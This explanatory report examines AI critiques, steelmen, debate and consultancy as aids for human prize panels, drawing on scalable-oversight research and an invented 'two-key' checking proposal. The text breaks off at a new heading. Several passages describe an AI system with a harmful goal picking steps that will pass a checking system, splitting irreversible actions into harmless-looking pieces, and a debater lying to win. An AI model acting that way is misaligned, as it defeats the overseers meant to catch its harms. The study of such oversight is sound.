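# AI-written critiques and debate as aids for human panels judging conceptual proposals

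## What a panel faces when entries have no right answer

Foundations and research groups sometimes offer prizes for written ideas, such as a plan for keeping advanced AI under human control or an essay on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A panel of human judges reads the entries and picks the winners. The judges have no answer key, and they usually have other jobs. One proposal for helping them is to have an AI write objections to each entry, write the best case for it, or debate it against a second AI before the judges decide. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably check unaided. A prize panel has the more modest goal of assessing more entries without lowering its standards, and this report examines whether these aids make that possible.

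The entries are conceptual proposals, meaning submissions whose worth rests on argument. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), a collection of critiques with expert ratings, defines the conceptual questions behind such proposals as those where nobody can realistically get at the true answer (the "ground truth") and there is no widely accepted method for working it out. People can still make progress on these questions by considering and debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a certain compound causes cancer is not, because researchers know what sort of study would settle it.

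When a programmer submits a code patch, the maintainers run their tests to see whether the bug is gone. When a mathematician writes a proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer checks every step. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AI has made ideas easy to produce in every field, but testing them remains slow and expensive in most sciences. The paper treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because their results can be checked in these ways. Biologists can eventually test an idea by growing the cells, but there is no such experiment for a plan to control an AI system that nobody has built yet.

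According to Cooper and colleagues, judges can still usefully assess such a plan because arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. If Alice proposes it, Bob might object that our moral reactions often depend on more than consequences, as when people recoil from pushing one man in front of a trolley to save five. He might also object that the theory is hard to apply when the amounts of good are infinite. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant, and people who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on that. The trolley objection is more central to the theory, though it will always depend on intuition.

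Cooper and colleagues concede that they have little theoretical justification for this view. They point instead to philosophy, where few of the big debates have ended but both sides recognise many of the same arguments as important. That seems right, but a prize panel must also turn better and worse arguments into a yes or a no, and two judges who agree about every argument may still weigh them differently.

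### The reading load at three contests

In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. In the call for entries, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coordinated the judging, described philosophy as looking for answers by thinking, "without the ability to observe answers". He had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words, a shortlisting round and then a panel of five judges. The competition received 90 entries. One judge withdrew because of timing, and another, the philosopher Bradford Saad, apologised that he had finished comments on only some of the winning essays in time for AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*.

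The judges' published comments offer a rare look at how such a panel disagrees. Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize, argued that much of wisdom is stored experience rather than reasoning done on the spot. Saad was persuaded that this distinction explains much of the difference between wisdom and intelligence. David Manley, another philosopher on the panel, thought that wise judgments differ from unwise ones mostly in reasoning that people can inspect, not in stored experience. Both had clearly read the work carefully, and no test could show which of them was right.

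The AI Worldviews Contest was larger. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for essays on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to lead to catastrophe. It roughly defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work for no more than a human would cost. It set no word limit but warned that it would find essays over 5,000 words harder to engage with. It received 135 essays. If each were 5,000 words long, they would total 675,000 words, and a judge reading 250 words a minute would need about 45 hours to read them, not counting time to think about them.

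Open Philanthropy planned to judge the entries in three rounds. A screening panel would first check, by blind grading, that each essay was a good-faith entry. Judges would then choose at least 24 finalists, and from those the six winners. Most large contests need some form of triage, a quick first pass that decides which entries get a full reading. Mistakes in triage are hard to see, because a good essay that drops out early gets no second look.

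In the later rounds of Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, two-thirds of the decision depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs about AGI's arrival or its dangers. The judges' initial estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if AGI came by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. A sound argument for a 45% chance of AGI by 2043 could therefore change one judge's estimate a great deal and another's not at all. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners, and that the judges liked some entries whose conclusions they rejected.

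The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) was more explicit about judges' time in its 2026 Epistemic Case Study Competition. FLF set aside about $200,000 for ways of using AI to investigate disputed questions, such as the origins of COVID-19 and whether eggs are good for people. These entries are only partly conceptual, since a judge can run a submitted tool and look at its output. In *Judging Criteria*, FLF told entrants that the real cap was on "judge attention budget, not artifact size". Judges would engage fully with up to about ten pages of each entry and skim the rest. On top of that reading, FLF asked judges to try out submitted tools and to compare entries with what off-the-shelf AI research tools produce on the same question. Judges could use AI for triage.

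Judges still disagreed when they could run the entries. In its verdict on Bruce Lewis's winning tool, which Lewis quotes in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (2026), FLF said that the judges disagreed about the tool's interface and remarked in passing that such splits were a theme of the contest.

### Why entries are getting cheaper to write than to judge

AI Impacts received 90 essays in 2024, and the organisers thought only one was obviously the unaided work of a language model. Two years later, the AI Philosophy Competition required essays written mostly by AI. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore set it up to find out how good AI is at philosophy. Each entrant could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic and had to explain how the AI had written them. The judges are human philosophers, including David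 Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and they expect to announce results at the end of January 2027.

One entrant, an AI agent calling itself Clips, produced an essay of about 2,300 words, then emailed the philosophy news site Daily Nous because it was having trouble with the rule that every entry needed a human custodian with a real name and email address. Weinberg (2026) published the message in *A Request from an AI*. An agent can produce twenty essays of that length for very little money, but a philosopher would need about ten minutes to read each one and much longer to judge it.

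This competition invited AI writing, so it cannot show what happens to contests that did not. Academic publishing gives a better idea. Later the same month, Weinberg reported in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) that some philosophy journals have had a flood of AI-generated submissions. The clearest numbers come from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, which received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. Its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, "or perhaps many more" without new rules, and limited each author to five. The public list of STOC 2027 submissions still has 1,665 papers, just over twice the old figure. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the 99 committee members would have about 17 papers to read.

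The committee attributes the growth to AI, which it says lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. These authors may also not know how high the conference's bar is, so they submit weak work that insiders would tend to hold back. The list gives only titles and authors, so AI's share of the growth has to be inferred, but other conferences have grown too. According to STOC's committee, the machine-learning conference ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

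A computer can in principle check the proofs in STOC papers, but this doesn't establish which correct results deserve one of a limited number of places. STOC's reviewers must judge that in much the same way as an essay panel. The committee responded partly by requiring more work from authors, who must now also record a video explaining their paper. AI aids would work on the judges' side of the imbalance, by helping them make each decision with less effort or make a better one.

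### One proposal and four ways to argue about it

Four such aids recur in the research: the critique, the steelman, debate and consultancy. They are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same entry. Suppose somebody submits the following invented proposal to a prize for ideas on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

> **The two-key proposal.** A powerful AI system may not take any irreversible step until a second AI system, built and trained by a different company, approves it. Because the systems have different makers, they will not share hidden faults, so a disaster requires both to fail at once. If each misses one harmful step in a hundred, the pair will miss only one in ten thousand.

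Engineers could test part of this by showing two of today's systems the same harmful plans and counting how often both miss the same one. But the prize would depend on the conceptual question of whether anyone could infer much from that count about far more capable systems, which might be trying to get a plan past the checker.

A **critique** is a text that argues that a particular entry is flawed. A good critique of this entry would challenge its use of the word "because", since different makers do not guarantee different faults. AI companies train their systems on much of the same text with similar methods, so a plan that fools one system may well fool the other. If the two always fail together, the pair misses one harmful step in a hundred, which is no better than a single system. A judge can redo that multiplication in a minute. A poor critique might complain that waiting for approval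 slows the first system down, which is true, but the entrant could readily accept it. A worse one might object that the first system could still delete its backups unsupervised. That sounds alarming but is false, because the rule already covers steps that people cannot undo, including deleting backups.

Sorting good critiques from bad ones also takes time. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate one critique of a short text. At that rate, one judge would need about 37 to 113 hours to rate five critiques for each of 90 entries. A panel could go faster because it would not need the seven separate scores that Cooper and colleagues gave each critique, but contest essays are longer than most of the texts in that study.

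A **steelman** is the strongest case for an entry, and it may go beyond what the author wrote. A writer making this case for the two-key proposal might concede that the two systems' faults overlap but argue that the plan is still worth having. If half of the harmful steps that fool the first system also fool the second, the pair misses one in two hundred, which still halves the risk. The writer might add that the second company should train its system on deliberately different data and occasionally plant harmful steps to measure the overlap. The entrant proposed none of this, so a panel that reads the steelman has to decide how much of its strength to credit to the entry.

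In a **debate**, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who then decides. The system arguing against the prize would bring up the shared training data, and its opponent would answer that a partial overlap still halves the risk. The first debater might then reply that the overlap will be worst where it matters most, since a system with a harmful goal will choose the steps most likely to look safe to any checker. If the debate goes as it should, the judge no longer has to assess the whole proposal and can spend the remaining time on whether the checking system can catch a plan that the other system designed to get past it.

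In **consultancy**, one AI argues for an assigned side without an opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. Suppose the AI is defending the two-key proposal, and the judge asks who decides which steps are irreversible. The AI could answer that the companies would agree on a list beforehand. It has no reason to volunteer that the first system might split one irreversible step into ten small ones that each look harmless, and if the judge doesn't think of this, nobody will raise it. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison, to find out how much a second debater adds.

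### What it means to keep the standard

A panel's judgment standard is how reliably it recognises worthy entries, rejects unworthy ones and treats like entries alike. A panel can improve at one of these while getting worse at another. Judges who read only critiques may reject more bad proposals but also more good ones, since almost any interesting proposal has something wrong with it. Steelmen could have the opposite effect, leading judges to accept more good proposals but also more bad ones. Two equally weak two-key proposals could also get different results if both have the shared-data flaw but the AI finds it in only one.

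Without ground truth, nobody can count how many worthy entries a panel missed. Contest organisers can measure how often independent judges reach the same verdict on an entry (inter-rater agreement), but judges can agree and still be wrong. Evidence about whether a panel's verdicts are right has to come from indirect sources, such as experiments on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges do not.

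There are three main positions on what AI should do for a panel. The first is to give judges AI-written critiques, because a person can often check a reported flaw much faster than find it. The second is to have AI argue both sides of every entry, because objections alone would bias a panel towards rejecting good work. The third is to leave assessment to humans, since a fluent argument can mislead a judge who has no right answer to check it against.

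## The case for giving judges AI-written critiques

The case for critiques is that flaws are harder to find than to recognise. A judge who reads the two-key proposal unaided has to notice that its odds depend on the two systems failing independently. Once a critic points this out, the judge only has to decide whether the complaint is fair.

Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's two main papers on AI critics, made this argument with a programming example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). People overlook many of the bugs in a large program. But if an AI points to a line and gives an input that it says will make the line go wrong, a programmer can check that line to see whether the AI is right. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation. Most computer scientists believe a precise version of this principle for a large class of mathematical problems, whose solutions,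 like those of Sudoku puzzles, are quick to check but may take very long to find.

For research, Leike's evidence comes from peer review. In an earlier essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he estimated that authors spend more than 1,000 hours on a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, while its reviewers might spend 12 hours in total. Yet review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of its papers, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree a little over 60% of the time.

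Leike thinks that AI alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to produce. He argues that otherwise a researcher who solved the problem could never convince anybody else. That is a good reason to hope that people can eventually recognise good ideas, but it doesn't show that a panel can do so in an afternoon.

The argument also covers only the flaws that a critic reports. If the critic finds none, the entry may be sound, or the critic may have missed a problem. Leike raised a similar worry, that an AI might write alignment proposals that look good to people but have flaws too deep for them to find. He described knowing which proposals are free of such flaws as a core difficulty.

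### Critic models for summaries

OpenAI's first large test used summaries of short texts. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, paid workers to write more than 6,000 questions about stories, news and Wikipedia articles, each with a short summary as its answer. A language model learned to write similar summaries, and the workers then critiqued its attempts. One critique was that a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom instead of a video game. The researchers trained the model to imitate these critiques and to predict both whether people would find a flaw in a summary and whether they would find a given critique helpful.

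Next, they asked workers to list every flaw they could find in new summaries, either alone or with up to eight AI-written critiques. Workers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They might have accepted some false critiques too readily, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Workers found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with critiques. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided workers' complaints valid and 71% of the assisted workers' complaints, so the extra complaints were about as good as the rest.

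The critiques didn't save time. In an earlier trial, workers took about 6.3 minutes per summary whether they had eight critiques or none, though they found 1.31 flaws on average with the critiques and 0.74 without. Critiques like these could help a prize panel read more carefully, but they wouldn't help it get through more entries. There may be more time to save on longer texts, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

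The critiques also made workers harsher, lowering their average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There was no answer key for the ratings, so the drop could be a correction or an overreaction, and most of the extra flaws were minor. Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help workers choose the better of two answers, which is closer to picking prizewinners than listing flaws is. Human-written critiques clearly improved the workers' choices, but the model's critiques made only a small difference, which could have been chance.

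The model could also detect flaws that it failed to put into words. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had it write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, they picked the answer that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people rated how serious the valid criticisms were, and the researchers picked the answer with the less serious criticisms. For summaries, the model's ratings led to better choices than its critiques did, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones.

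The gap was reversed on some artificial tasks, such as addition. Part of the gap may not matter to a judge, since Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could have recognised a careless worker's writing style without knowing what was wrong with the answer. In his essay, Leike calls the gap surprisingly small, though he found it worrying that larger models did not close it. If an AI gives an entry a low score and can't explain why, the panel has no reasoning to check.

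### Critic models for code

Because Saunders and colleagues' critic learned by imitation, it was unlikely to raise an objection that no worker would have thought of. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead trained a critic, CriticGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared several critiques of the same program, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

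This method depends on people knowing which critique is better, which is hard to judge when nobody knows what is wrong with the program. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They could then rate critiques knowing what a good one should find. They agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was thorough or full of quibbles. A prize panel has no planted flaw to help it settle disagreements about critiques.

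The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters who did not know who wrote each review preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also gave human reviewers CriticGPT's draft reviews to edit. The edited reviews were about as thorough as the AI's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than the AI's reviews, but more than the reviews people wrote alone. The reviewers often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own. This fits the supporters' argument, because people left most of the search for bugs to the critic and improved its work mainly by recognising its mistakes.

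Those mistakes were partly a result of thoroughness. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir". CriticGPT's critique correctly identified that the program checked only how a file's path began, so a folder with a similar name would pass. The critique then overstated several lesser issues, including that the program opened files only for reading. In general, critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones.

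McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their system drafted 28 candidate critiques of a program, scored each for predicted quality, and added a bonus for every problem the critique listed. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more false claims. The researchers did not know which bonus size would help human raters most.

CriticGPT also seemed to help outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. Contractors who saw a critique reporting a problem lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of such answers. The two groups are not quite comparable, since the first includes only answers the critic had flagged. The contractors may also have believed some false reports.

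In the test closest to a panel's work, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the working one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, because it could not find the bugs in these harder programs. Judges get little help from a critic that can't find flaws, even if they are good at recognising them.

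### AI code reviewers in 2025 and 2026

Code critics have since come into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe one that checks every proposed change to OpenAI's code. They say CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can run code to test a suspicion and can read the whole codebase, whereas most earlier reviewers were given only the proposed change and a little of the code around it. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. When it comments on a change inside the company, the author alters the code in 52.7% of cases.

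The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted it to report findings that score highly on this formula:

> (chance that the finding is right × cost it would save) − cost of checking it − (chance that it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

A true but trivial comment can therefore have negative value. The formula would apply to a prize panel too, but checking a comment would often take more effort, because a judge can't test an argument by running it.

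Anthropic sells a similar tool, Code Review, which sends several AI agents to look for bugs in parallel. According to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests*, a verification step filters out false alarms, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. The tool does not approve changes by itself. According to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026), the share of code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, and its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, since a busy engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

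Even good AI critics have not clearly reduced the workload of human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) drew on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. People who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. AI review may still help, because the people with the most to review may be most eager to use it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort but added comments and did not make reviews faster.

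*Level Up!* also found that AI is shifting human reviewers' attention towards high-level concerns such as a program's design and intent. These are the parts of code review that most resemble judging a conceptual proposal.

### From code to arguments

McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because people can check fairly objectively whether a reported bug is real and important. Applying their results to a prize for ideas means assuming that a proposal's flaws are in specific places, that judges can check whether a flaw is real once they see it, and that finding one makes the proposal less worthy. The two-key proposal only partly fits each assumption.

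The proposal's most obvious flaw is its assumption that systems from different makers will have different faults, which a critic can quote from a single sentence. Another problem is a tension that the author never mentions, so a critic has to describe it without a sentence to quote. If the companies define "irreversible" narrowly, the first system can do a lot of damage without asking anyone. If they define it broadly, the second system must approve thousands of routine emails and payments, and the first may become too slow to be worth using.

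McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines of a program. Most of the critiques in Saunders and colleagues' experiment pointed out something missing, but their critic could compare each summary with the original text. There is no such text to show what the two-key proposal left out.

A judge can check the objection about shared training data by doing a little arithmetic and looking at what AI companies train their systems on, but nobody can look up whether two far more capable systems would miss the same harmful plan.

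A programmer who doubts a reported bug can usually run the program to check. In his essay, Leike leaves open how much easier evaluating work is than producing it when no such test is available. He suggests that if a program might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. A panel judging a plan for AI systems that don't exist yet is in a similar position. Without a test, judges may also accept an objection because it sounds decisive. Cooper and colleagues' dataset includes a decisive-sounding objection that three expert raters scored at or near zero.

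The most troublesome assumption is that finding a flaw lowers an entry's worth. When a reviewer finds a bug, the programmer can fix it and improve the program. A prize panel usually judges the entry as it stands, so it has to decide how much of the proposal survives the objection. The overlap in training data invalidates the claim of one in ten thousand, but a second key that only halves the risk might still deserve a prize.

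Cooper and colleagues' ratings allow for this by scoring how central the attacked point is separately from how well the attack succeeds. One text in their dataset defends approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly on the grounds that voters can be honest without thinking strategically. A critique points out that voters still have to think strategically, since someone who likes two candidates must decide whether voting for the second would hurt the first. Four raters gave this critique full or nearly full marks for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 out of 1 overall. None of them rated the point it attacked above 0.5 for centrality. A panel that only counted correct objections would not take centrality into account.

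### How much an objection should count

A made-up example shows how much a convincing objection should change a judge's estimate that an entry is flawed. Suppose a prize receives 100 entries, and half have a fatal flaw, meaning one that should rule them out. The critic makes a convincing objection to 80% of the flawed entries and 30% of the sound ones, which is 40 flawed entries and 15 sound ones. Since 40 of these 55 entries are flawed, a convincing objection raises the chance of a fatal flaw from 50% to about 73%. Of the 45 entries without a convincing objection, 10 are flawed, so the absence of one lowers the chance to about 22%.

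The objection's value comes from the difference between the two rates. The table keeps the rate for flawed entries at 80% and varies the rate for sound ones.

| Sound entries that draw a convincing objection | Chance of a fatal flaw after an objection | Chance of a fatal flaw without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

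In the bottom row, the critic raises convincing objections to sound entries as often as to flawed ones, so the judge learns nothing from them. A more persuasive critic can therefore be less useful. If it raised convincing objections to 95% of flawed entries and 90% of sound ones, a convincing objection would raise the chance of a fatal flaw only from 50% to 51%.

There is some reason to expect AI critics to object often to sound entries. Saunders and colleagues' model had to produce a critique whenever asked, even for a perfect summary. Most of the programs CriticGPT was trained on had bugs. A critic trained mostly on flawed work may also report flaws in a sound proposal.

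The example assumes that the judge has no prior opinion of the entry. In practice, a judge who has already noticed a flaw learns nothing when the critic repeats it, so critiques are most useful when they raise problems the judge would have missed.

Judges can also make objections more informative by checking them. Suppose they reject 10 of the 15 mistaken objections and keep all 40 correct ones. Then 40 of the remaining 45 objections are correct, so a proposal whose objection survives checking has an 89% chance of having a fatal flaw. Supporters of critiques expect judges to do roughly this. But if judges dismiss correct and mistaken objections at the same rate, the chance stays at 73%.

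## The case for arguing both sides of each entry

The organisers have asked an AI to find fault with each entry, but nobody has the job of answering it. To tell correct objections from mistaken ones, judges need to know how the entrant could reply, and the entrant is absent. Supporters of two-sided argument therefore think that a panel reading only objections will reject too many good entries.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that when an AI points out a flaw, people may be unable to judge whether it is real, because the AI's criticism can itself be flawed, and so can any reply to it. The paper proposes a debate that continues until a person knows enough to decide. A panel could also try something simpler and have an AI write the strongest case for each entry to go with the critique.

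### Steelmen and who gets the credit

An AI writing a steelman can clarify the entry or repair it. It might clarify the two-key proposal by pointing out that the entrant requires a different company to have "built and trained" the second system, which rules out a company that only adjusts a copy of the first. It might repair the proposal by adding something the entrant didn't mention, such as that the second company should keep its system secret so that the first system can't practise against a copy.

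Clarification helps when judges would otherwise dismiss a good idea because its author explained it badly. Even experts can misread short texts. When Cooper and colleagues' raters gave the same critique very different scores, they discussed why, and a rater who had overlooked something, such as another reading of the text, could add a revised score. A judge skimming a badly written 5,000-word essay will probably miss more than those raters did. Entrants from outside the field may benefit most from clarification, although they can now ask an AI to improve their writing before submitting.

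Repair is harder to handle, because the panel may reward an argument that the entrant never made. An example from Cooper and colleagues' dataset shows how much a small repair can matter. The argument being critiqued is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objected that the first premise already contains a moral claim. That premise only reports a belief, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique found the moral claim in the second premise, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

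Both critiques correctly conclude that the argument fails, and an AI asked to steelman the bad one could easily produce the good one. The raters scored each critique as written. A panel has to decide whether to judge entries the same way or to judge their steelmanned versions.

If the panel judges the text, entrants get credit only for what they wrote. Judges can still use a steelman to understand an entry, but they ignore any point they can't trace to a passage in the entry. Having the AI quote the passage behind each point could make this easier. No entrant then benefits from ideas the AI added, but the panel will turn down some entries that one easy repair would make excellent.

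If the panel judges the idea at its best, it is less likely to lose those entries. This suits a funder who wants promising ideas and doesn't mind who completes them. However, the AI then deserves part of the credit, and vague entries gain the most because they leave the most for the AI to fill in. Suppose one entrant spends a month estimating how often AI systems from different companies share faults, and another submits a single sentence proposing that companies check each other's AI. The AI might turn both into much the same steelman. The panel would then have little reason to prefer the entrant who did the work, which would discourage future entrants from doing similar work.

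Organisers may need to choose between these rules even if their scoring system seems to settle the matter. Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest gave the most weight to how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs. A judge who changes her estimate after reading both an essay and its steelman may not know which of them persuaded her. She could avoid this by recording an estimate after each, but that takes longer. A funder could also use both rules, awarding the prize for the text and offering a separate grant to develop the idea.

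Judges who read a steelman alongside a critique get both sides, but they still have to work out which points answer each other. In a debate, the AI systems do more of that work.

### How the debate game works

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most useful true information.

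Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each makes the reply that matters most instead of listing every advantage of both places, so the judge follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If Alice is a strong debater and has no answer to the point about expedited passports, there probably isn't a good one. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can see who won.

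The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because an honest opponent needs to find only one inconsistency in a liar's whole story. They therefore let a debater win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several. They expected some judges to find this unnatural, because competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered.

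The rule also works poorly when the case for a proposal combines many weak considerations, since refuting one leaves most of the case intact. For these cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the other debater had overstated their confidence in it.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) treats the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as something to test, and researchers have since tried debate with human judges. The paper's own experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. When the liar could leave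 its answer open and win through any mistake by the judge, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. A panel could likewise make debaters commit to a position at the start. But the liar in the experiment could only choose misleading pixels, not show false ones, and a panel could not impose the same limit on debaters.

Debaters in Irving and colleagues' original game choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend something it believes is false. But if a panel assigns one AI to argue for every entry, that AI will sometimes have to defend a hopeless one. Organisers could reduce the pressure on it to mislead by letting it concede.

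### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate is most powerful when the debaters can keep splitting a disagreement into smaller ones. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Checking a million numbers would take the judge far too long, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

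The same idea has a general mathematical form. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on entry q after reading a case x for it and an objection y, where 1 means accept. If both debaters play perfectly, the entry wins a two-turn debate when

> ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means there is some case x that the judge will accept whatever objection y the opponent raises. With only a steelman, a case only has to convince the judge when nobody objects. If the advocate can answer the objection with a reply z, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) = 1.

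More turns of debate let a judge with limited computing power settle harder questions. A judge who only checks proposed solutions can handle problems like Sudoku. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can extend this to every problem in a class called PSPACE, as long as the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an extremely long time.

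The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and it replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never makes a mistake. It covers only questions with definite answers. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges. They also worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If the judge and both debaters disagree about a premise, a debate that follows only one line of argument may never reach that premise.

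### A three-turn debate on the two-key proposal

An invented debate shows how far this narrowing can go with a conceptual proposal. The opponent first points out that the entrant sets no limit on how often the first AI system can resubmit a plan that the second has refused. If the second system wrongly approves one harmful plan in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will approve at least one of a hundred reworded versions of a harmful plan.

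The judge can check most of this by reading the proposal, which sets no limit on resubmissions, and by calculating that 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.63. The assumption that the mistakes are independent is less certain, because a system that refuses a plan once may be likely to refuse a reworded version.

In the second turn, the advocate replies that the first system should stop after any refusal until people have investigated, so that it gets one attempt instead of a hundred. The judge can see that this would help, but the entrant didn't propose it. The opponent has won this point if the panel is judging the entry as written, but the debate continues if the panel is judging the best version of the idea.

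The opponent uses the third turn to attack the repair, arguing that the second system will also refuse some harmless steps. If it wrongly refuses one in a thousand, and the first system asks for approval a thousand times a day, the first system will have to stop about once a day. The opponent predicts that companies will get tired of these interruptions and switch the rule off.

Again, the multiplication is easy to check, and engineers could measure the rate of false refusals in today's systems. But whether companies would switch the rule off has to be forecast, and it depends on things like what their competitors do and whether there has been a recent accident. The debaters could argue about how other industries have treated frequent false alarms, but the judge would still have to decide whether AI companies would behave similarly. Even if the judge were sure that companies would keep the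 rule, the panel would need to decide whether the extra safety is worth a daily stoppage. This is a value judgment, and splitting it into smaller questions won't produce a question that anyone can answer by looking it up.

The debate has still been useful, because two judges who first disagreed about the whole proposal may now disagree only about whether companies would tolerate daily stoppages. The panel could also record each judge's opinion after every statement, a test that Irving and colleagues suggest. If the third statement changes most judges' minds, a fourth might change them back, so the panel shouldn't stop there.

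Value judgments also affect which arguments are worth making. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, argued that an AI trained to be truthful could not simply tell people the right thing to do, because people value different things. A debater has to know a judge's values to know which points are relevant. Michael also warned that people are often wrong about what they want. If one judge on a panel cares about preventing the worst disasters and another about cost, the same debate may help one much more than the other.

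### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

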